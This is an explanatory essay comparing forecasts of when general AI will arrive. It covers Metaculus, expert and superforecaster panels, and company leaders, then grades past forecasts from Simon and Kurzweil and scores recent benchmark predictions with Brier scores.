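The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that anyone can join Metaculus, and that the site combines people's forecasts and scores them for accuracy. Forecasters can change their answers at any time. By late February 2026, about 1,800 people had answered the question about the four-part test, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki.

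The newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026) gave the median that month as 2031. It had been 2032 or 2033 for most of 2025, and 2060 in 2020. The combined forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI by sometime in 2027, so the chance by the end of 2029 was between 25% and 50%, or about 40% if it rises evenly from 2027 to 2031. A second Metaculus question, with an easier test, had a median of around 2027.

The 25% point is the probability of AGI by 2027 in the combined forecast. The newsletter made the common mistake of reading it as the share of forecasters who expected AGI within eighteen months. If every forecaster gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, the combined figure would still be 25%, though none of them would think AGI likely by then.

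### Company leaders and other individuals

By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025). That means by about April 2030, but the three had no shared definition of AGI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The statement gave no date. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that these companies were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

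The title "AI 2027" can mislead. When the report came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still put most of the probability on the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about this in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

Several people besides the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published much earlier dates in November 2026, after the research organization METR reported that AI was speeding up progress inside Anthropic. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have said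 superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow down (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The condition matters because Christiano also thinks it "pretty likely" that people will need to slow the process in some way. If a slowdown had a 30% chance of happening and would rule out superintelligence within the year, the overall probability would be about 23%.

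Other people looked at the same evidence and changed their forecasts less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely and warned that some people were overreacting. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) described largely endorsing METR's findings at first, then growing less and less comfortable with having done so.

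### The forecasts side by side

The sign ≈ marks an estimate worked out from the published figures.

| Who | Asked | Milestone | Chance by end of 2029 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | HLMI | – | 2061 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2022 | HLMI | 10% | 2060 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Oct 2023 | HLMI | ≈15% | 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Oct 2023 | Full automation of labor | Under 10% | 2116 |
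| AI researchers (Todd) | Dec 2024 | Solving a Millennium-type problem | – | About 2054 |
| Panel experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | ≈5% | ≈2057 (2050 if it happens by 2100) |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | – | 2047 if it happens by 2100 |
| Metaculus (*AGI Timelines*) | Feb 2026 | Four-part test | ≈40% | 2031 |
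| Heads of three AI companies (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | By Apr 2025 | AGI, no shared definition | Predicted within five years | – |
| Dwarkesh Patel (Patel) | Nov 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Expects it by 2030 | – |
| Paul Christiano (Mowshowitz) | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | About 33% within a year, if nothing slows | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (Patel) | Nov 2026 | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Before 2029 |
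| Ege Erdil (Patel) | Nov 2026 | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | 2040 (full automation) |

Most of the general milestones here are harder than AGI as Kurzweil defined it in 2024. Christiano, for example, was forecasting AI much better than people at almost everything. An easier milestone should arrive no later than a harder one, so the same forecasters should give Kurzweil's AGI a probability at least as high as the table shows. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts also stop at the end of 2028, a year before the deadline.

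All the group forecasts in the table predate both AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and METR's report in November. The panel and Metaculus forecasters would probably give earlier dates now, but we can't tell from the table how much earlier.

### How far to trust each group

AI researchers know the technology, but they are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", as Grace and colleagues point out. Most also don't work with the leading companies' unreleased models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field.

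AI Impacts has partly checked whether some kinds of researchers were more likely to answer its 2023 survey. Its *FAQ* explains that staff looked up demographic details of many researchers who hadn't answered, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This makes a bias by age or country less likely, but people who think the whole question silly may still have ignored the invitation. The mix of respondents does affect the dates, because in all three surveys researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

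The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a wider range of knowledge, including economists, who may know more about how companies adopt a technology. Its superforecasters have shown that they can put sensible probabilities on uncertain events, though mostly in geopolitics. Panelists seem to revise their views cautiously. On a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9, the experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. This caution keeps forecasters from being swayed by hype, but it makes their forecasts less accurate when the technology really is changing quickly.

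Metaculus scores its users' forecasts, which gives them a reason to be careful, at least on questions that close soon. The score for a milestone that might be decades away may come too late to matter much. People who spend their spare time forecasting AGI are also likely to find it more plausible than the average person does.

Company leaders can see models that outsiders haven't used, so they are the best informed about the next year or so. But they also need to raise money for enormous data centers, which is hard to do while predicting that AGI is forty years away. Even honest executives are a selected group, because people who thought AGI was near were more likely to found or join these companies. The employees' statement of July 2026 is somewhat better evidence. In it, they asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. People who only wanted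 to sell AI would be unlikely to request that, though a slowdown that also bound competitors would hurt each company less.

The people who revised their forecasts in November had the newest information, but their revisions were not independent. They were reacting largely to the same METR report, and they talk to each other. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, for helping with significant parts of the essay, and Patel interviewed Christiano the same month. People whose dates haven't changed also have less reason to publish a post about it, so readers who follow the news will see a higher share of revisions than they would in a random sample of experts.

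### Why sincere experts differ by decades

The gap shrinks when we compare forecasts of the same milestone made at the same time. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about whether AI can rapidly improve AI. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does all the research, progress will probably accelerate a lot, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will soon disappear. Erdil doubts that better software alone, running on the same computers with much the same data, can produce years of progress in months. He gave that a 10–20% chance over the following three years.

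A modest disagreement about the chance of rapid self-improvement can separate two medians by many years. Suppose two forecasters agree that, without rapid self-improvement, general AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the forty years from 2030 to 2069. They disagree only about the chance that rapid self-improvement delivers it before 2030, which one puts at 20% and the other at 55%. The first spreads the remaining 80% over forty years, at two percentage points a year, and reaches 50% at the end of 2044. The second passes 50% before 2030. Their medians are more than 15 years apart, yet both think that general AI by 2029 is a serious possibility. Patel reported that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different.

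Tadepalli notes that people also disagree about what happens after AI research is automated. Sceptics argue that AI would still need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it could take a long time. METR measured progress inside an AI company, so its findings don't show whether an AI that is superb at AI research would soon be superb at law or medicine too. The report therefore gives people who expected a long delay at that stage little reason to change their minds.

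Experts also disagree about whether today's methods can produce AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling means building similar systems with more computing power and data. The question was not about timing, so the figure isn't a forecast that AGI is far away, although people often cite it as one. A respondent could believe that AGI needs one new idea and still expect somebody to have it in 2027.

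The figure does show that in 2025 most respondents thought something was missing. That is evidence against forecasts that assume larger versions of the same models will be enough, but weaker evidence against Patel or Kokotajlo, who expect AI itself to find many of the missing ideas. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, and it becomes vaguer as companies change how they train their models. Two researchers could agree on what a future system will look like and still disagree about whether it counts as a scaled-up version of 2025's systems.

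## Checking forecasts made before 2020

Forecasters have predicted dates for general AI since the 1950s, so many of their forecasts are now old enough to check. The most famous ones failed decades ago, and people often cite them to dismiss any new date. But some of the quotations are less reliable than they look, and the best-known study of such forecasts contained a serious error.

### The most quoted forecasts

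Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early forecasts to their original sources and read them in context. These are the best known:

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
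| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" within ten years | 1967 | Not by the deadline |
| Herbert Simon | 1960, often cited as 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines will set off an "explosive development in science" around 1978 | About 1978 | Failed |
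| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | "Within a generation", the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | 1990s | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1973–1978 | Failed, and Minsky denied saying it |

In a 1957 talk reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, mentioned a working program that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that could play basic chess. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that he had made four predictions and published them with his colleague Allen Newell in 1958. *ComputerChess History* attributes the chess forecast's failure to researchers grossly underestimating how complex human thinking is.

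Many of those researchers also believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. They were wrong about that too, because when the chess forecast came true, thirty years late, AI still wasn't general.

Most sources, including Timelines Wiki, date Simon's forecast about "any work" to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant general AI, because the same passage predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face services. This reading seems too generous to Simon. People can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, because they can specialize where the machines' lead is smallest. Simon's caution about which jobs people would lose did not extend to what machines would be able to do.

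The 1970 quotation is the boldest in the table and the least trustworthy. It comes from journalist Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and one of Shakey's researchers said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky wrote the 1967 forecast himself, so it is the one to cite.

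Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, if people built one within a century at all. That range ended in 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. In the eight years since 1962, his central date had slipped by sixteen years. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single year, but both of these ranges were too narrow.

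Most researchers were more cautious than these three. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists in or near the field on when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom label their figures from the same poll as percentages, but these add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Converted to percentages, they are similar to Muehlhauser's, at 29%, 31% and 40%.

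If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median was about 2014, some forty years ahead. That was also too early, but Simon had allowed only half as long. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident people were, so some of the answers may have been little more than guesses.

After the early failures, few experts named a date for general AI, contrary to the common joke that it has always been "twenty years away". Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in the main collection. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs that apply a specialist's rules. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

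### Forecasts that machines would fail

So far, a dated forecast of general AI can only have failed by being too early. Suppose that in 1970 one person forecast it for 1990 and another for 2090. We already know that the first was wrong, but we can't know whether the second was too late until general AI arrives. To find forecasts that were too late, we have to look at abilities that machines already have.

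In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translating between languages takes intuition, which computers can't have. Language models now translate routinely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saw the same obstacle as Taube but was more careful. He wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require computers to have "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text, and that this might take time and significant innovation.

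The best-known sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. People often say he predicted that no computer would beat even a ten-year-old at chess. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself. He maintained that he had only been describing the programs of the time, which did play badly.

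Muehlhauser read the report and found that AI researchers had often misrepresented it. Dreyfus was partly to blame, because he tended to write that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about those methods, and for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) similarly found that Dreyfus was more reliable than the experts who launched the field at Dartmouth College in 1956, although they should have been more reliable than him.

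Dreyfus's scepticism proved most wrong about chess. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, without anything like a grandmaster's insight. He was right that people think differently from such programs, but a machine didn't have to think like a person to win.

Some later forecasts may still prove to have set the date too far in the future. At a Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, 41% of those voting said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In March 2016, 80 AAAI fellows answered a question about when superintelligence would arrive. None expected it within ten years, which was correct, but 67.5% put it more than 25 years away and 25% said never. If it arrives in the next few years, more than nine in ten of them will have been wrong.

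### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Famous quotations are a poor sample because people remember the most extreme ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered them from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

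Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability, or the median member's date for a group. Some forecasters had dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, and he did not adjust those dates.

These rules can make a large difference. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing. But the second phrase can be read as a range from now to about 100 years from now, with a midpoint only about 50 years away.

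Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 forecasts they labeled "expert" (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). One explanation is that such a date is convenient for forecasters, because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to check during their current careers.

The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that newer forecasts might share the same biases. This is weak evidence because a forecast made in 1970 for 2070 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group was bound to contain mostly short-range forecasts.

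They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017). If people tied the date to their own deaths, older forecasters would have given much shorter waits. Many forecasters did expect to live to see AI, but a thirty-year-old who predicts it in twenty years would expect that whatever their motive.

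Armstrong and Sotala had other reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge best when they repeatedly face similar problems and soon learn whether they were right. The arrival of general AI is a single event, and a forecaster may wait decades to find out.

They also distinguished "grind" (steady work) from "insight". Video game companies can estimate fairly well when a game will be finished, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which by then was more than 150 years old. Forecasters who base their predictions on faster computers treat general AI as grind, but many never showed that it needs no new insight.

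### Corrections to the study

The comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. The label "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, so an expert who gave reasons was counted as a "non-expert". Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups.

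Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. The 2012 study does not support its original conclusion, that experts forecast AI no differently from amateurs, though people still quote it.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. Of the researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The clustering still appeared in most groups, but it was much weaker among other AI researchers than among those who had chosen to work on AGI.

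AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years and some other entries, and by adding some that were missing. That left 65 forecasts. All six made before 1980 had a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, so the early forecasters were probably unusually optimistic.

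Public statements also tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people who expect general AI soon are keener to say so. This is a reason to give less weight to dates from interviews and social media, where most of the 2029 forecasts come from.

Even the cleaned collection is far from a random sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

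### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book, the main source of the 2029 date, also made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade each one "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". A second group of volunteers, from a site called Youtopia, made a separate assessment.

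In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 on the same scale. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* includes their instructions, which were to judge accuracy alone and ignore how specific or trivial a statement was. Slashdot reported that 52% of the grades were plain "false". The volunteers gave especially low grades to predictions about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images realistic enough to fool people about who was in the room.

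| Graders | Predictions for | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he mostly meant that the predictions would come true within a few years. If only the entirely correct ones count, his score is still 78%, so leniency about dates explains only a small part of the gap.

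Most of the gap seems to come from how loosely he interpreted his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He had also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers to support this. He had expected translating telephones to be in common use, and his evidence was largely apps released in the last few months of 2009.

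Some of his complaints about critics are fair. A few critics picked out his failures and ignored most of his successes, and volunteers may not have known which products were already on sale. But both groups of volunteers scored him far below 86%, and Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Luu was harsher still in *Futurist predictions*, finding 7% of the Kurzweil predictions on a Wikipedia list accurate. A magazine-style article had cited that list alongside the 86% figure. Luu also accused Kurzweil of "rounding up" the data behind his forecasts. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the worldwide figure was about 0.3 years and the American one about 0.2.

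These percentages don't measure skill directly, because an easy prediction counts as much as a hard one. For example, one volunteer marked as false a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but marked as true a prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many old forecasts were too imprecise to judge.

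Some evidence also favors Kurzweil. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. A reader of the 2009 grading observed that his software predictions had generally done better than those about hardware and biology. Several of the software predictions, including practical speech recognition and translation apps, came true only shortly before 2019. His prediction of general AI is mainly about software, so his overall score may understate how seriously to take it.

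His rule about lateness matters for 2029, however. In the same 2010 essay, he described a film he was making in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He conceded that he would lose his bet with Kapor in that case, but argued that his vision would still be "essentially correct". A forecast that a computer would pass by the end of 2029 would be wrong if the first pass came in 2033.

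### What the failures imply for 2029

Past failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of a date. Simon saw real progress, but his chess forecast was still off by thirty years. Good's forecast was wrong even though it covered a twenty-year range. A forecaster who is sure of 2029 needs to explain why this forecast is more reliable than theirs.

But the failures don't show that general AI is far away. The same forecasts were wrong whether it arrives in 2028 or in 2128, so their failure can't help us choose between those dates. The years without general AI are some evidence in themselves, but a year counts the same whether or not somebody had predicted success in it.

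When we discard a bad forecast, we should therefore go back to what we would have believed without it, which need not be a low probability. In 1990, a sceptic could have pointed out that Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion had passed 23 years earlier and concluded that one was still far off, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov seven years later. "ComputerChess History", written shortly before that match, predicted that beating him might take only "a few years". By then, people could use the strength of existing programs to judge how much was left to do.

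## Checking forecasts made since 2020

The early forecasters mostly gave single dates for distant events. Since 2020, forecasters have also answered narrower questions with near deadlines, such as what score AI would reach on a mathematics test by the end of 2025. Many gave probabilities, and enough deadlines have passed to show which groups expected too little or too much of AI.

### Scoring a probability

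If an event happens after someone gave it a 7% chance, the forecaster wasn't necessarily wrong, because events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

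Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A score above 0.25 is worse than the forecaster would have got by answering 50% every time.

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down and give infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Because the event happened, Todd's score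 on this question is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. If the deadline had passed without a solution, the score would have been 0.07², or about 0.005.

The squaring also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is q but reports p. Their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest when p = q. Someone who believes 30% but says 60% to sound bold should expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21.

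One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose first report was *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. That forecast scores 0.81, hardly better than Todd's. The same panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, but its experts disagreed widely, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the quartiles as 30% and 81%.

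### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. One aim, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to learn whether people's accuracy on near-term questions is linked to their long-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had an answer, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall.

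Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The questions covered the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that happened, and experts gave 24.6%. If we treat these as yes-or-no questions, the Brier scores are at least 0.82 and 0.57, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The groups' scores are higher if their probabilities varied between questions, because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

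Averaging only over advances that happened can exaggerate the problem, since it leaves out those that forecasters rightly thought unlikely. But the superforecasters' predictions of how much computing power companies would use to train AI, a more basic matter, had also already proved wrong, as 80,000 Hours points out. It adds that they didn't know much about AI, and skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently doesn't make up for that.

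### Researchers' dates for particular tasks

AI researchers know much more about the technology, but they also predicted dates that were too late for the tasks we can check. In the AI Impacts survey of 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. A year later they moved the date to 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could definitely do this by 2024 and perhaps in 2023, while researchers were filling in the second survey.

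The researchers did worse on mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 medians as 22 years (2045) for proving theorems that a top journal would publish and 27 years (2050) for solving a long-standing problem of the Millennium Prize kind. In the December 2024 survey, the median for the second milestone was about 2054, roughly four years later, even though the full title of AI Impacts' summary of that survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, includes "sooner than we thought". AI solved such a problem less than two years after that survey.

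We can't work out a Brier score from a median alone, because we need the probability for a particular deadline. If researchers had spread their first 50% evenly over the thirty years to 2054, they would have given about 3% by the end of 2026, for a score of 0.93. They may have put more weight on the early years, but they would have needed at least 50% by 2026 to match someone who knew nothing.

### The 2025 panel

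The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began in 2025, when AI was already good at mathematics and programming. Its benchmarks included LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, and FrontierMath, a set of original problems that, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The FrontierMath forecasts below come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and most of the outcomes come from Todd. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

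| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (experts) | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026, well above average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem (experts) | 10% chance by 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
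| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 80% time horizon (experts) | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

The time horizon in the last row is the length of software task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. It is the weakest test of the panel because some panelists may have seen the result before they answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the baseline was 1.5 hours, and METR published the 3.1-hour result on May 8. Still, AI had nearly reached the experts' end-of-year forecast with more than seven months left. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had extended the existing trend and concluded that AI could complete hours-long software projects in 2027–2028, so extending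 the trend also produced too slow a forecast.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, expected faster progress than most panelists but still underestimated it on both benchmarks. One reason was that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends. The other was a mistake about how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low and doubling at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points in the next period will be surprised by a rise of four points, then eight.

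### A group that expected general AI soon

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes another 2025 survey, of 421 people mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Many already expected fast progress, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. All the questions had the same deadline, the end of 2025.

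| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults to fix | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
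| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

This group did far better on benchmarks than the others, although it had some luck with the timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that, a year before the deadline, o3 had already beaten the median FrontierMath forecast of people who answered before the announcement. The 40% forecast therefore looks accurate largely because of people who answered late.

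The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The companies' true annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, the Brier score, is 0.26, about the same as the score for answering 50% each time.

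Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but the second was slightly more accurate overall, though the difference could easily be chance. So we can't use accuracy on next year's benchmarks to decide which date for HLMI to believe. People can agree on how fast scores will rise but disagree on how much the scores matter, as Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the more sceptical Erdil do.

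### Company leaders

Company leaders seldom attach probabilities to their public statements, so we can only check whether the events happened on time. An anonymous website, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), marks these three forecasts for 2025 as missed:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any single human.
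- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI agents would join the workforce.

Amodei's forecast is the hardest to grade because the outcome depends on whose code we count. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so for them he may have been wrong mainly about the date. Altman's is also vague, because a company that gives an agent a few routine jobs could say the agent had joined the workforce. Musk's was clearly wrong, and the later forecast of AGI as soon as 2026 has less than four weeks left. The strongest public models still don't meet the stricter definitions of AGI.

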